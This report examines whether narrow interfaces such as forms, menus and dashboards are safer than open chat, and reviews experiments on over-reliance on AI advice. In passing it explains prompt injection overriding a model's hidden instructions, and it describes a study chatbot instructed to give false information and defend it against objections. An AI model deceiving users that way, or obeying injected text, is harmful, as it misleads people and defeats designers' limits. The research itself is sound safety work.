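# Narrow command interfaces and open conversation as a safety choice in AI products

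## What a narrow interface restricts

AI systems have two broad kinds of interface. In an open conversation, such as a ChatGPT session, the user and the system exchange free text or speech with no set order or end. In a narrow interface, the user, the system or both can choose only from a limited set of inputs, outputs or actions, as with a menu, a form or a list of commands. Either kind may use a language model, a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Chatbots date back to the 1960s, but they became the ordinary way to use AI only in the 2020s, when language models made their replies good. Designers and engineers now argue over whether the chat format itself causes some of the harm that AI products do, and whether a narrower format would prevent that harm without drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

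A narrow interface restricts both what the user can tell the system and what the system can reply. For example, a traveller who wants to fly home a day later than booked can enter a booking reference on the airline's form, pick a date, see the available flights with their extra cost, then choose one and confirm the change. In a chat, the traveller can also explain that their mother is ill and ask the airline to waive the fee. The system can ask whether a nearby airport would do, or mention a waiver the traveller had never heard of, but it can also describe a waiver that does not exist. The form's fixed fields and options prevent that error, and they also leave the traveller no way to mention the illness.

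### Five restrictions

The form and the chat differ in several ways at once, and so do most products that move from one to the other. A design can restrict:

- input, or what the user may enter (a date picker accepts dates and nothing else);
- output, or what the system may say;
- action, or what the system may do, such as change a booking or issue a refund;
- order, or who decides which step comes next;
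- session, or how long an exchange lasts and what the system remembers afterwards.

Five common designs differ greatly in these respects. The last, the agent, is a language model that acts through software tools and chooses some or all of its own steps.

| Design | Input | Output | Action | Order | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Exact commands, which users can combine | Whatever the programs print | Anything the commands allow, including deleting files | User | Open-ended |
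| Menu-driven chatbot | Listed choices | Usually stock replies | The few functions behind the menu | Designer | Usually one task |
| Form with a model behind it | Set fields, perhaps one free-text box | Model's text or score, in a set place | Usually none beyond returning a result | Designer | One submission |
| Open chat | Any text | Any text the model's training and filters let through | None, unless the designer adds tools | User and model, turn by turn | Long, sometimes with memory across sessions |
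| Free-acting agent | Any goal, plus whatever the agent reads on the way | Any text | Every tool the agent holds | Mostly the model | Can run long without the user |

An interface can therefore be narrow in one respect and open in another. A command line requires strict syntax but can still wipe a disk. An open chat with no tools lets users discuss any topic but can't take actions outside the conversation. A menu-driven chatbot looks like a conversation but limits the user to preset options at each step.

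### Who enforces the limit

A designer can restrict a model by giving it an instruction. The airline tells the model to discuss only flights and never promise a refund, using hidden instructions that the model receives before the traveller's first message. The model will usually comply. But the instruction is only part of the text the model reads, and other parts can override it, such as a long conversation, an insistent customer's messages, or a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the model reads that it then treats as an instruction.

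The alternative is to enforce the limits in ordinary software. If the airline's program gives the model no refund function, the model can't issue a refund, however the request is worded. If the program accepts only four dates, it will reject any other. The security engineer ekr (2026) says that nobody yet knows how to secure agents completely once they read material from third parties. That is a good reason to prefer limits that don't depend on how the model behaves.

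However, software can enforce only what it can check. It can count turns (a turn is one message from the user and the reply to it), match a choice against a list, or reject a badly formed date, but it can't check an instruction such as "be honest". Designers fill some of this gap with guardrails, which check what goes into or comes out of a model. Some guardrails are plain rules, while others use a second model that can fail in the same ways as the first. Software also enforces the designer's mistakes every time. If the right flight is missing from the list, the user can't choose it, even after explaining the problem.

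### What can go wrong

Manipulation is influence on beliefs or choices that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Most experiments measure persuasion, which is broader because it includes honest argument. Limits on output should matter most, because a system that can only pick from sentences an editor has approved cannot compose an appeal to a particular person. Limits on input help somewhat, because a user who discloses less gives the system less information to exploit, and a short session leaves less time for attachment to form. Limits on action don't protect users' beliefs, though they may stop a misled user from buying something immediately. A fixed order could make manipulation easier because it gives control to the designer, who can manipulate people through menus, for example by making the option to cancel a subscription hard to find.

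Developers train chat models to keep to the character of a helpful assistant, and persona drift is a model's gradual move away from that character during a conversation. The obvious remedy is to limit the session, since a fresh start clears whatever has built up. Limits on input and order reduce the opportunity for drift, because a user with only four buttons cannot draw the model into a role over forty turns. Output filters block a sentence only after the model has drifted far enough to write it. Limits on action do not prevent drift, but they limit the damage it can do.

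In task drift, a model gradually loses track of what the user asked for as instructions arrive over several turns. A form should help because it collects every requirement before the model starts. A fixed workflow, in which a designer or ordinary software sets the sequence of steps in advance and a model may fill in parts, should also help if the software passes the original request along at each step. If the output must restate the request in set fields, the user can spot a missing item, and a confirmation screen gives them another chance to do so before the system acts. Shortening the session can make drift worse, because software that discards early turns may also discard a requirement, such as a traveller being unable to fly before noon.

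Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley called it misuse and tied it to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice or training does not eliminate it. Design is therefore an attractive place to look for a remedy, but it is hard to predict which design would work. A bare output such as "Decline" has no fluent prose to persuade the user, but it also gives the user nothing to check. A user limited to buttons cannot ask why. A fixed order of steps seems promising because it might make people commit to their own answer before they see the system's. A limit on the system's actions might require the user's approval, but people tend to give approval without checking. A limit on session length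 probably matters least, since a user can over-rely on a single wrong answer.

### The argument before language models

Computer scientists were debating this decades before there was a usable chatbot. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) argued against the proposal that people should instruct computers in English or Dutch instead of a formal programming language. Its supporters assumed that if the machine did more of the work, the human would do less. Dijkstra replied that communicating across an interface is also work and that a badly chosen interface can increase the work on both sides, which is why engineers had come to prefer what he called "narrow interfaces".

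Dijkstra's deeper argument was that formal text excludes much nonsense because it has to satisfy a few simple rules. In a good programming language, many slips produce error messages instead of the wrong answers they would produce in a worse one. Everyday language lacks this filter, and Dijkstra thought its "naturalness" came down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". In an earlier note on notations that made programs look like ordinary mathematics and English, he warned that a checker who knew the problem but not programming would recognise the familiar words and be satisfied.

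Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmable in plain language would be as hard to build as to use. That suspicion has not held up, since language models now write working programs from plain requests every day. Haldar argues in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* that Dijkstra's hostility would be a mistake now. Dijkstra's point about undetected errors still holds, because it didn't depend on such machines being impossible, but it gives menus limited support. A programming language is strict about form and nearly unlimited in what it can express, so his argument supports exact input and has little to do with giving people fewer choices.

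*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs between a person and a machine, in terms that designers still use. The gulf of execution is the work of turning a goal into something the system accepts, and the gulf of evaluation is the work of finding out from the machine's state whether the goal was met. In the paper's example, an operator who wants to control how fast the water level in a tank rises, but has only a gauge of the current level, must watch it over time and work out the rate mentally. A gauge that shows the rate closes the gulf of evaluation.

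Conversation does well on execution, since the traveller just says what they want, but it looks weak on evaluation. Hutchins and colleagues distinguished conversational interfaces, in which the user and system talk about a world that isn't shown, from model-world interfaces, in which the objects are on the screen and change when the user acts on them. A conversational system can tell the traveller "Your flight is now on Thursday", while the airline's form can show the booking itself.

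They acknowledged that a specialised interface makes tasks that fit its terms easy, but that outside them "nothing can be done". They also worried that people who learn to think in an interface's terms may stop forming intentions it cannot express. A piano has one key for each note, which makes it the more direct instrument for playing middle C. A violin has an infinity of positions, many of which produce no proper note at all, but it is the more direct instrument for a player who wants vibrato.

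By 1997 the rival to direct manipulation was the software agent, and Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated the two approaches at two conferences (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation", wanted visible objects, quick and reversible actions, and results that the user could predict. He argued that people can take responsibility for what happens when they can see and control it. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders in which odd lines turned out to be groups arrested in drug raids and processed together. A viewer spots this pattern at once, but he doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate it. Maes answered that computing had become too large and changeable for ordinary people to manage directly, so they would have to delegate. She compared this to car repair, saying that even a perfect interface for fixing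 her engine would not make her want to fix it.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces, and said that users must understand an agent and be able to take back control. She also confined her case to errors that do little harm, such as a badly chosen web page. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman said that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. The agents of 1997 were also limited by present standards. One of Maes's agents sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and the agent negotiated within those limits. Today we would call that a narrow interface with some freedom over timing. Shneiderman considered natural-language interfaces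 a commercial failure, a fair judgment in 1997 that is plainly wrong now.

Horvitz responded to the dispute in 1999 by proposing to combine automated services with direct manipulation in a program for scheduling meetings. In 1989, well before the debate, Johnson and Roberts had observed in *Direct manipulation* that interfaces in which people handle objects encourage them to think of the computer as a tool, while natural-language interfaces encourage them to think of it as an assistant or a coworker, a difference that bears on trust.

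Research on automation dealt separately with how much the machine decides. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed a ten-point scale. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Midway up, the computer suggests one option and carries it out if the human approves. One level higher, the human has a limited time to veto it. At the top, the computer acts and ignores the human. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that a designer can set the level separately for four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a flight search that ranks every option and then waits for the user to click one automates most of the analysis but leaves the choice almost entirely to the user.

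This scale doesn't measure whether people talk to the machine or press buttons. A single button marked "rebook me" can rank far higher on it than a long chat about travel plans. A NASA presentation on automation reports the usual finding, that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and adds that transparency can reduce the problems. So if a study replaces a chat with a menu and also changes how much the machine decides, either change could account for the result.

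### The argument now

Jeffrey Snover, a retired Microsoft and Google engineer who invented the PowerShell command line and is a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes the strictest position against chatbots. He calls making a general chatbot safe a mathematical impossibility. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), he argued that safety is a property of whole systems and that a model is only a component. In *Chatbots* (2026), he applied this argument to the product. A safety analysis starts by naming the system, its goals and the losses to prevent. Snover argues that because a general chatbot's goal is to answer whatever the user asks, the possible losses are unlimited and nobody can write a specification to prevent them. Developers are left fixing problems after each scandal.

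Snover's remedy is the "Chatbot for X". A bank would map the subjects its chatbot should handle, then check every input and output against that map and block anything outside it. Advanced systems would also check the model's intermediate reasoning. In Snover's view, errors would remain, but they would be normal software errors with normal fixes.

The impossibility claim looks too strong, because one rule can cover an unlimited number of requests. A chatbot with no payment function, for example, makes no wrong payments, whatever people type. The remedy is also weaker than it sounds. Snover's check restricts input and output by subject, but a bank chatbot that invents an overdraft rule is still on topic. The check also leaves order and session as open as before, so it would seem to do little about over-reliance or task drift.

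Not everyone accepts the view that safety belongs only to the system. Narayanan and Kapoor defended a similar view in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, but they allowed exceptions, such as content that is harmful in any setting. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some protections work best inside the model and others around it, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. That seems right, and it makes the interface one layer of protection among several.

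Most designers who write about this want a mixture of chat and other controls. Yocco's 2026 guide, *Matching AI Modality To User Intent*, describes a traveller running through an airport with a coffee in one hand. The airline's assistant makes them type a long booking reference into a chat box, then puts the new gate at the end of a paragraph about the weather. Yocco would keep chat for vague or exploratory questions, use forms where the system needs several exact details, and use sliders and filters for complex settings. Piras, in *When Words Cannot Describe*, adds that a blank box doesn't show users what the system can do, and suspects that chat became the default partly because it is cheap to build. Narayanan Venkit, Gautam and Ghosh (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that choosing chat is not neutral, because it has social, economic, legal and environmental effects.

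In *Chat UI and the invisible sandbox*, Benson accepts the complaint about blank boxes but rejects hard limits, because a model that can't go off topic also loses the flexibility that makes conversation worthwhile. He prefers cues, such as an opening question, a chat window attached to one spreadsheet, or a set of optional buttons. These cues make the intended path easier but, in this report's terms, restrict nothing, so a determined or distressed user can ignore them.

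Benson also gives one of the better safety arguments for conversation. OpenAI's Deep Research, which compiles long reports, asks the user several questions before it starts. A misunderstanding at the first step could ruin everything by the hundredth, and asking early takes little effort. The user can also tell from bad questions that the system has not understood, before relying on the report. A form can ask questions too, but only those its designer foresaw.

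Other defenders of open conversation stress access. Piras quotes several, including Jesse Lyu of the device maker Rabbit, who expects natural language to be so intuitive that nobody will have to learn how to use it. People who don't know a menu's vocabulary can describe their problem in their own words, and they can say when something goes wrong. Yocco, who is not an advocate of chat, recommends voice for people whose hands or eyes are busy. But a blank text box shuts out people who can't guess what it can do, just as a menu shuts out people who get lost in it.

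In a comment on Snover's post, one reader countered with the example of a customer who asks a bank why it turned down a loan. A useful answer may touch on credit law, the economy and the customer's other debts, and by then "the perimeter of 'Banking' is actually just the perimeter of 'Everything.'" The same reader had asked Microsoft's Copilot a pointed question about a former Microsoft chief executive and got only indirect answers. The reader remarked that if the question had mattered, a less constrained model was one click away.

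## Loan decisions with a dashboard, a menu-driven chat and a free chat

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports one of the few experiments to put narrow and open interfaces around the same AI advice. This experiment also concerns loans. The researchers had 306 people judge loan applications with an AI's help, and varied how they could question the AI's verdict. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, the field that tries to show how a model reached its output.

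### The set-up

The participants came from the recruitment site Prolific, and few of them knew much about machine learning. Each judged ten loan applications, which each listed eleven facts, such as the applicant's income, the size of the loan and whether there was a credit history. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's assessment and made a final decision. At both stages they also named the three facts that had influenced them most. They earned £4, plus five pence for each correct decision.

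The AI that gave the verdicts was a conventional classifier trained on loan data, not a language model. He and colleagues picked the ten applications so that the classifier was right on seven and wrong on three. In a pilot, 20 people working without AI got about 60% right. Following the AI would therefore improve accuracy on average but sometimes lead people to the wrong decision.

Each participant belonged to one of five groups:

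- No explanations: the participant saw the AI's verdict and nothing else.
- Dashboard: the participant could also open five tabs, each with a different kind of explanation.
- Button chat: a scripted chatbot offered the same five explanations. The participant pressed buttons, picked from lists or filled in values, and the designers had written every message in advance.
- Steered chat: this was the button chat with added prompts about the three facts the participant had just named, so that people would compare their own reasons with the AI's. It resembles cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice.
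- Free chat: the participant could type anything to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 ran the same explanation tools and described the results in its own words. Five suggested questions appeared on the screen as well.

The explanations were standard. Participants could see how a single fact affects creditworthiness in general, which facts counted most for a particular applicant, and the smallest change that would reverse the decision. They could also alter the application and get a new decision, or follow the steps of a decision tree.

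The dashboard and the button chat both restrict input and output, and in the button chat the designer also largely sets the order. The free chat loosens all three restrictions. Every group got the same verdicts and made the same two-way choice at the end, so the experiment varied how people explored the reasons for the advice, not the advice itself.

### Measuring over-reliance

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that the usual measures, which count how often people agree with an AI, don't reveal over-reliance, because people should agree when the AI is right. The informative cases are those where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for these cases.

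Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept their first answer, counting only cases where that answer was right and the AI was wrong. A low RSR means over-reliance on the AI.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. A low RAIR means the person often ignores good advice.

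Suppose Ana judges ten applications, and the AI is right on seven of them. Working alone, she gets six right: four that the AI also gets right and two that it gets wrong. She should ignore the AI on those last two, but she keeps her answer on one and switches to the AI's on the other, so her RSR is 0.5. Of the three applications that only the AI got right, she switches to its answer on two, so her RAIR is 2/3, or about 0.67. Both were wrong on the tenth application, so it counts towards neither measure. Her final score is seven out of ten.

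Suppose Ben starts with the same answers as Ana and then copies the AI every time. His RAIR is a perfect 1 and his RSR is 0, and he also ends with seven out of ten. Accuracy alone can't show that Ana caught one of the AI's mistakes while Ben would never catch any.

### Results

| Group | RSR | RAIR | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 minutes |
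| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Button chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Steered chat | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Free chat | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 minutes |

The largest gap in RSR is between the group without explanations and the four groups with them. All four had a significantly lower RSR, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences that large. People in the group without explanations saw only a verdict, which gave them no reason to abandon what they already thought. Dashboard users kept their right answers about half as often as that group did. Since the dashboard is a narrow interface, this counts against the idea that a narrow interface prevents over-reliance.

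The free chat was significantly worse than the dashboard on RSR. Neither the button chat nor the steered chat was shown to differ from the dashboard. He and colleagues report no significant difference between free typing and buttons, although 0.11 for free typing is well below the 0.23 and 0.26 for buttons. The clearest evidence against open conversation therefore comes from comparing it with a dashboard, and it doesn't establish that a menu-driven chat would have been safer.

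The RAIR results were somewhat more favorable to explanations, but only the button chat did significantly better than no explanations in the follow-up comparison. Even that result is shaky, because the overall test for RAIR came out at 0.026 and missed the researchers' significance threshold. They had lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0125 because they were testing four hypotheses. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), when Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR, they found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR, so explanations evidently don't always cause the damage seen in the loan experiment.

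Accuracy did not differ reliably between the five groups. Every group averaged below the AI's 70%, so a participant who always followed the AI, as Ben did, would have beaten all five averages. Over-reliance did little harm in this experiment because most people were worse judges of loans than the AI. It would do more harm where the person is the better judge or is there specifically to catch the AI's mistakes.

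The explanations slowed people down. Dashboard users took significantly longer than people who saw only a verdict, users of the two scripted chats took longer still, and free-chat users took the longest. Free-chat users spent nearly three times as long as people who saw only a verdict, with no reliable gain in accuracy.

He and colleagues also tested whether participants had learned which facts mattered to the AI. They compared the three facts each person named with a ranking of all eleven facts by their weight in the AI's verdict, and gave more credit for facts near the top. Free-chat users scored significantly worse than users of the dashboard and of both scripted chats, even though they had called up that ranking more often than users of the scripted chats had.

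The averages are also odd. Taken at face value, free-chat users gave up right answers about 89% of the time when the AI was wrong, but wrong answers only 48% of the time when it was right. The AI's mistakes may have looked unusually convincing, since its confidence was high in two of the three. The scoring might also contribute, because three wrong verdicts gave each participant at most three chances to show self-reliance, and someone who misjudged all three applications alone had none. If such people counted as zeros, they would pull RSR down, especially in a group that tended to agree with the AI from the start. The researchers have posted their data and code as *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*, so anyone can check this.

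### An illusion of understanding?

He and colleagues suspect that explanations make people worse at spotting bad advice because of the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts how people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works, but lose that confidence when someone asks for a detailed explanation. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied the same illusion in non-technical users who read explanations of an AI's individual predictions, and whose sense of understanding also fell when the researchers examined it. In the loan experiment, GPT-4's fluent answers might have made people feel that they understood the AI's reasons, and so less inclined to doubt its advice.

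Some of the results fit. Free-chat users had the lowest RSR and the poorest grasp of which facts mattered. Across the groups with explanations, people who felt they understood the important facts better tended to have a lower RSR (correlation −0.29).

But people who scored well on the objective test also had a lower RSR, and the correlation was almost the same, at −0.30. There is no sign that real understanding protected people, as it should have if false understanding were the problem. There is also no good evidence that the free chat inflated users' confidence in the AI. Its users reported slightly less trust than users of the other explanation interfaces, though the difference was not significant.

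The objective test is flawed because it partly measures deference to the AI, which makes these results harder to interpret. Participants named the facts that had influenced their own decision, and the researchers scored those answers against the facts that had influenced the AI. Someone could therefore understand the AI well and still get a low score because they thought it was weighing the wrong facts. Participants who adopted the AI's priorities would get high scores and would also agree with it more, including when it was wrong.

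A proper test of the illusion would ask people to rate their understanding before and after they explain or predict the AI's behaviour. The loan experiment did not do this. Other research does suggest that conversation makes people feel better informed. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people who discussed an AI explanation with a system called EMCEE reported larger gains in understanding than two comparison groups did. But an illusion would also inflate self-reports, so this result can't settle whether they understood more.

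The illusion is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't clearly favour it over simpler explanations. Free-chat users spent an average of 62 minutes on a task that the researchers had expected to take 30, and tired people may accept the AI's verdict. Some also asked GPT-4 for its opinion, with questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If its reply repeated the classifier's verdict, a participant could easily have mistaken it for a second opinion. That would explain why people followed the AI without learning its reasons.

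### What else changed with the free chat

He and colleagues preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before they collected data, but they added the free chat in a follow-up, so its results are exploratory. They also appear to have recruited its 61 participants separately, so random assignment gives less assurance that these people resembled the others.

A bigger problem for the present question is that the free chat differed from the button chat in at least two ways. Participants could ask what they liked, and they read answers GPT-4 wrote for them instead of stock text. Either difference could have lowered RSR. Participants also chose different explanations. Button-chat users averaged about 13.5 lookups of a fact's general effect, against 3.6 for free-chat users, who looked more at explanations of the individual verdict. The button chat showed its options in a fixed order,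 which may have steered people towards the general explanations.

Even the difference between the dashboard and the chats could come partly from the number of explanations people saw, if explanations themselves encourage people to defer to the AI. Chat users had to view at least two kinds of explanation for each application, a rule the researchers describe only for the chats.

GPT-4 is also an old model. A current one would probably choose explanations better and describe them with fewer mistakes. That might not reduce over-reliance, because better writing could also make a wrong verdict more convincing.

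An experiment would need two more groups to separate the effect of free input from that of fluent output. One group would type freely and get fixed answers, and the other would press buttons and get answers written by a language model. Nobody appears to have run this version or directly repeated the original experiment.

### Newer comparisons

However, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla built a chat that combines free typing with fixed answers (*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, 2026). It explains a classifier's predictions of heart disease. The user types a question, and a language model picks which explanation tools to run and writes a message describing what comes next. Ordinary software then runs the tools and shows the results in fixed templates. The software never sends those results to the language model, so the model can't misreport them. The designers chose this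 arrangement partly to keep patient records away from the outside company that runs the model.

The remaining weak point is the choice of tool. On a benchmark of 343 turns, the model that Barbu and colleagues used in their user study picked the right action with the right details 87% of the time. When the user had not said which patient they meant, some of the other models tested silently chose patient 0 or patient 1. The template would then show a genuine result for the wrong person, and the user could not tell from the result itself that anything was wrong.

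Five people with healthcare backgrounds used both this chat and a dashboard with the same explanation methods. When asked which factor had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five named the factor that mattered most across patients, because the screen showed the two rankings close together. The chat confused one participant in a different way: when asked to describe the predictive model, they described the language model that ran the conversation. Five people are too few to support a general conclusion, and the tasks did not measure over-reliance, but designers could check for both errors.

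Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, came closer to measuring whether people can catch an AI's mistakes. They deliberately trained a model on too little data so that it would make visibly absurd forecasts of bicycle rentals, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw the same charts of how the model worked. Half could also ask a language model about the charts, and the other half could consult a fixed page of questions and answers on the topics the chat was designed to cover. Everyone practised on 16 forecasts with feedback, then worked without help.

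The chat made no significant difference. Its users identified 34% of the regions where the model went badly wrong, compared with 31% for readers of the fixed page and 17% expected from guessing. On questions about how the model worked, chat users scored 50% and page readers 47%, and the two groups' own forecasts were about equally accurate. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, which seems too confident for a preliminary study of 42 people who made only modest use of the help available. Still, the two kinds of help were more closely matched in content than in the loan experiment, and the apparent harm from open conversation did not recur.

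Participants in both groups also forecast rentals better than the model, whereas no group in the loan experiment did better than the AI. The bicycle participants knew in advance that the model was imperfect, and it got half of their practice examples badly wrong. Those conditions may have mattered more than the choice between a chat and a page of text.

Other recent work compares chats and dashboards as ways of finding information, with no AI verdict to accept or reject. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial managers three increasingly difficult tasks using simulated factory data. Some used a dashboard, and others asked a chatbot built on GPT-4o that could only read the same data. Overall accuracy was 76% with the chat and 73% with the dashboard, which was not a significant difference. The chat felt like less work, but its advantage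 shrank as the tasks became harder. On the easiest task, chat users were faster and scored 93%, compared with 86% for dashboard users. On the hardest, they scored 47% compared with 50%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once, while a chat user has to remember earlier answers and can't easily see what those answers are based on. That fits the older worry that conversation makes results hard to check. But the managers didn't seem to trust the chat blindly. They were no more willing than dashboard users to act on its information alone, but more willing to rely on it after checking with another analytical tool. These were questionnaire answers, and people who say they would check an answer don't always do it. An earlier exploratory study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial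 Decision Tasks* (2026), also found that neither interface was better overall, with users' confidence split evenly between the chat and the dashboard.

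## Guided questions and forced checks as aids to catching errors

Some researchers plant mistakes in an AI's answers and watch who finds them, rather than asking people whether they would check. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people do three tasks with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend it if anyone objected.

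### Planted errors in an open chat

Each task called for a different way of checking the chatbot:

- Quiz: participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong order with invented reasons, such as that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. Common sense was the main check.
- Article summary: participants summarised a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot altered 11 of its facts. Where the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, for example, the chatbot said cells. The article itself was the check.
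- Trip planning: participants gathered information for a visit to Copenhagen. The chatbot supplied 20 false details, including wrong admission prices, which a web search could expose.

For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that reached the person's final answer. Someone whose summary repeated four of the 11 altered facts would score about 0.36. For the quiz, everyone ranked one set of items with the chatbot and another without it, and the score reflected how much further their ranking was from the expert ranking when they used the chatbot.

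People with low reliance scores on the summary and trip-planning tasks tended to start by reading the task page closely. Several said they had a rough answer in mind before turning to the chatbot. In trip planning, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs without editing them. Those with low scores pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. In the quiz, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item they ranked, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

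Nine people in the quiz paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window, apparently because something seemed wrong. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Yet they still showed high over-reliance, and one said the chatbot had "convinced me". Being able to ask about an error is one of the main attractions of open conversation, but it didn't help here because the chatbot answering the questions had made the error. This chatbot had been told to defend its answers, and an ordinary one might have conceded the mistake.

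These patterns are correlations, and some result partly from how the score is calculated. Pasting a whole paragraph copies its planted errors into the answer, while someone who writes a very short itinerary will repeat few errors even if they noticed none. The 15-minute limit also encouraged haste, and the researchers had told participants to use the chatbot.

Everyone used the same open chat, so the experiment can't show whether a menu or a form would have helped people catch more errors. It does suggest habits that a design might encourage, such as reading the task first and forming an expectation. For instance, Liu and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, making users who have barely looked at the task confirm a short statement of its goals before they send a prompt.

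### Set questions before the model starts

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues tested a structured start with people using a language model to build web pages. Their Question-Guided Format asks the user to describe the project in one to three sentences and, optionally, to list the facts the page should display, such as species, habitat and danger level for an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures. The user then answers multiple-choice questions in five categories: when and where people will use the page, its tone, its main actions, what should stand out, and what to avoid. Each question also has a box for free text. Software combines the answers into one detailed prompt, and Google's Gemini model uses it to write the code.

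Twelve people from a university community each built one page this way and another by typing into an ordinary chat box. The researchers balanced the order of the two methods and of the two projects. Participants could ask for revisions with either method, so the main restriction was on how they began.

The guided format took almost 16 minutes longer on average. Participants then typed about 24 fewer words when asking for revisions, a small benefit for the extra time. They reported similar workloads with both methods and thought the finished pages matched their intentions about equally well. Eight of the 12 still preferred the guided format, and ten said it had made them think harder about what they wanted.

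Seven participants complained about how long the process took. Four noticed questions that repeated earlier ones, and four felt that the questions limited their creativity. The delay may also mean that users catch errors later, because a quick first draft gives them something to criticize, and some users only discover a missing requirement when they see the page without it.

Nobody counted faults in the finished pages. Fewer revisions could mean that the first version was better, or that people who had just worked through a long questionnaire were more willing to accept what they got. The format probably helps people remember requirements, which guards against incomplete requests, but it has no step that helps them notice the model's mistakes.

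### Making people think before they accept advice

Diagnostic errors often come from jumping to a conclusion rather than from lack of knowledge. Medicine has therefore adopted checks at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a pause, or a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis. These checks are called cognitive forcing functions, and the steered chat in the loan experiment resembled them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

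In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and pick a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The rest used one of three forcing designs, which gave the same suggestion and explanation in a different way:

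- Decide first: participants made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- Ask: the advice stayed hidden unless participants clicked a button to see it.

The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrate.

| Group | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
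|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forced checks reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the checks also led people to reject some good advice. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forced-check designs did not differ reliably, so the results don't show which one a designer should choose.

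Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than advice shown immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use them often, though neither difference was significant. Across the designs, people handled the AI's mistakes best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least, which is awkward for companies selling AI products. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expects that professionals in medicine or law may accept the extra mental effort, but that people typically abandon consumer apps that demand it.

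The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' "need for cognition" (how much they enjoy effortful thinking) and split them at the midpoint. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, where the gain was not significant. The two halves improved more evenly at finding the source of carbohydrate, from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. So forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking less to spot the AI's mistake, but it didn't reliably help them choose the best replacement.

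### Later results with language models

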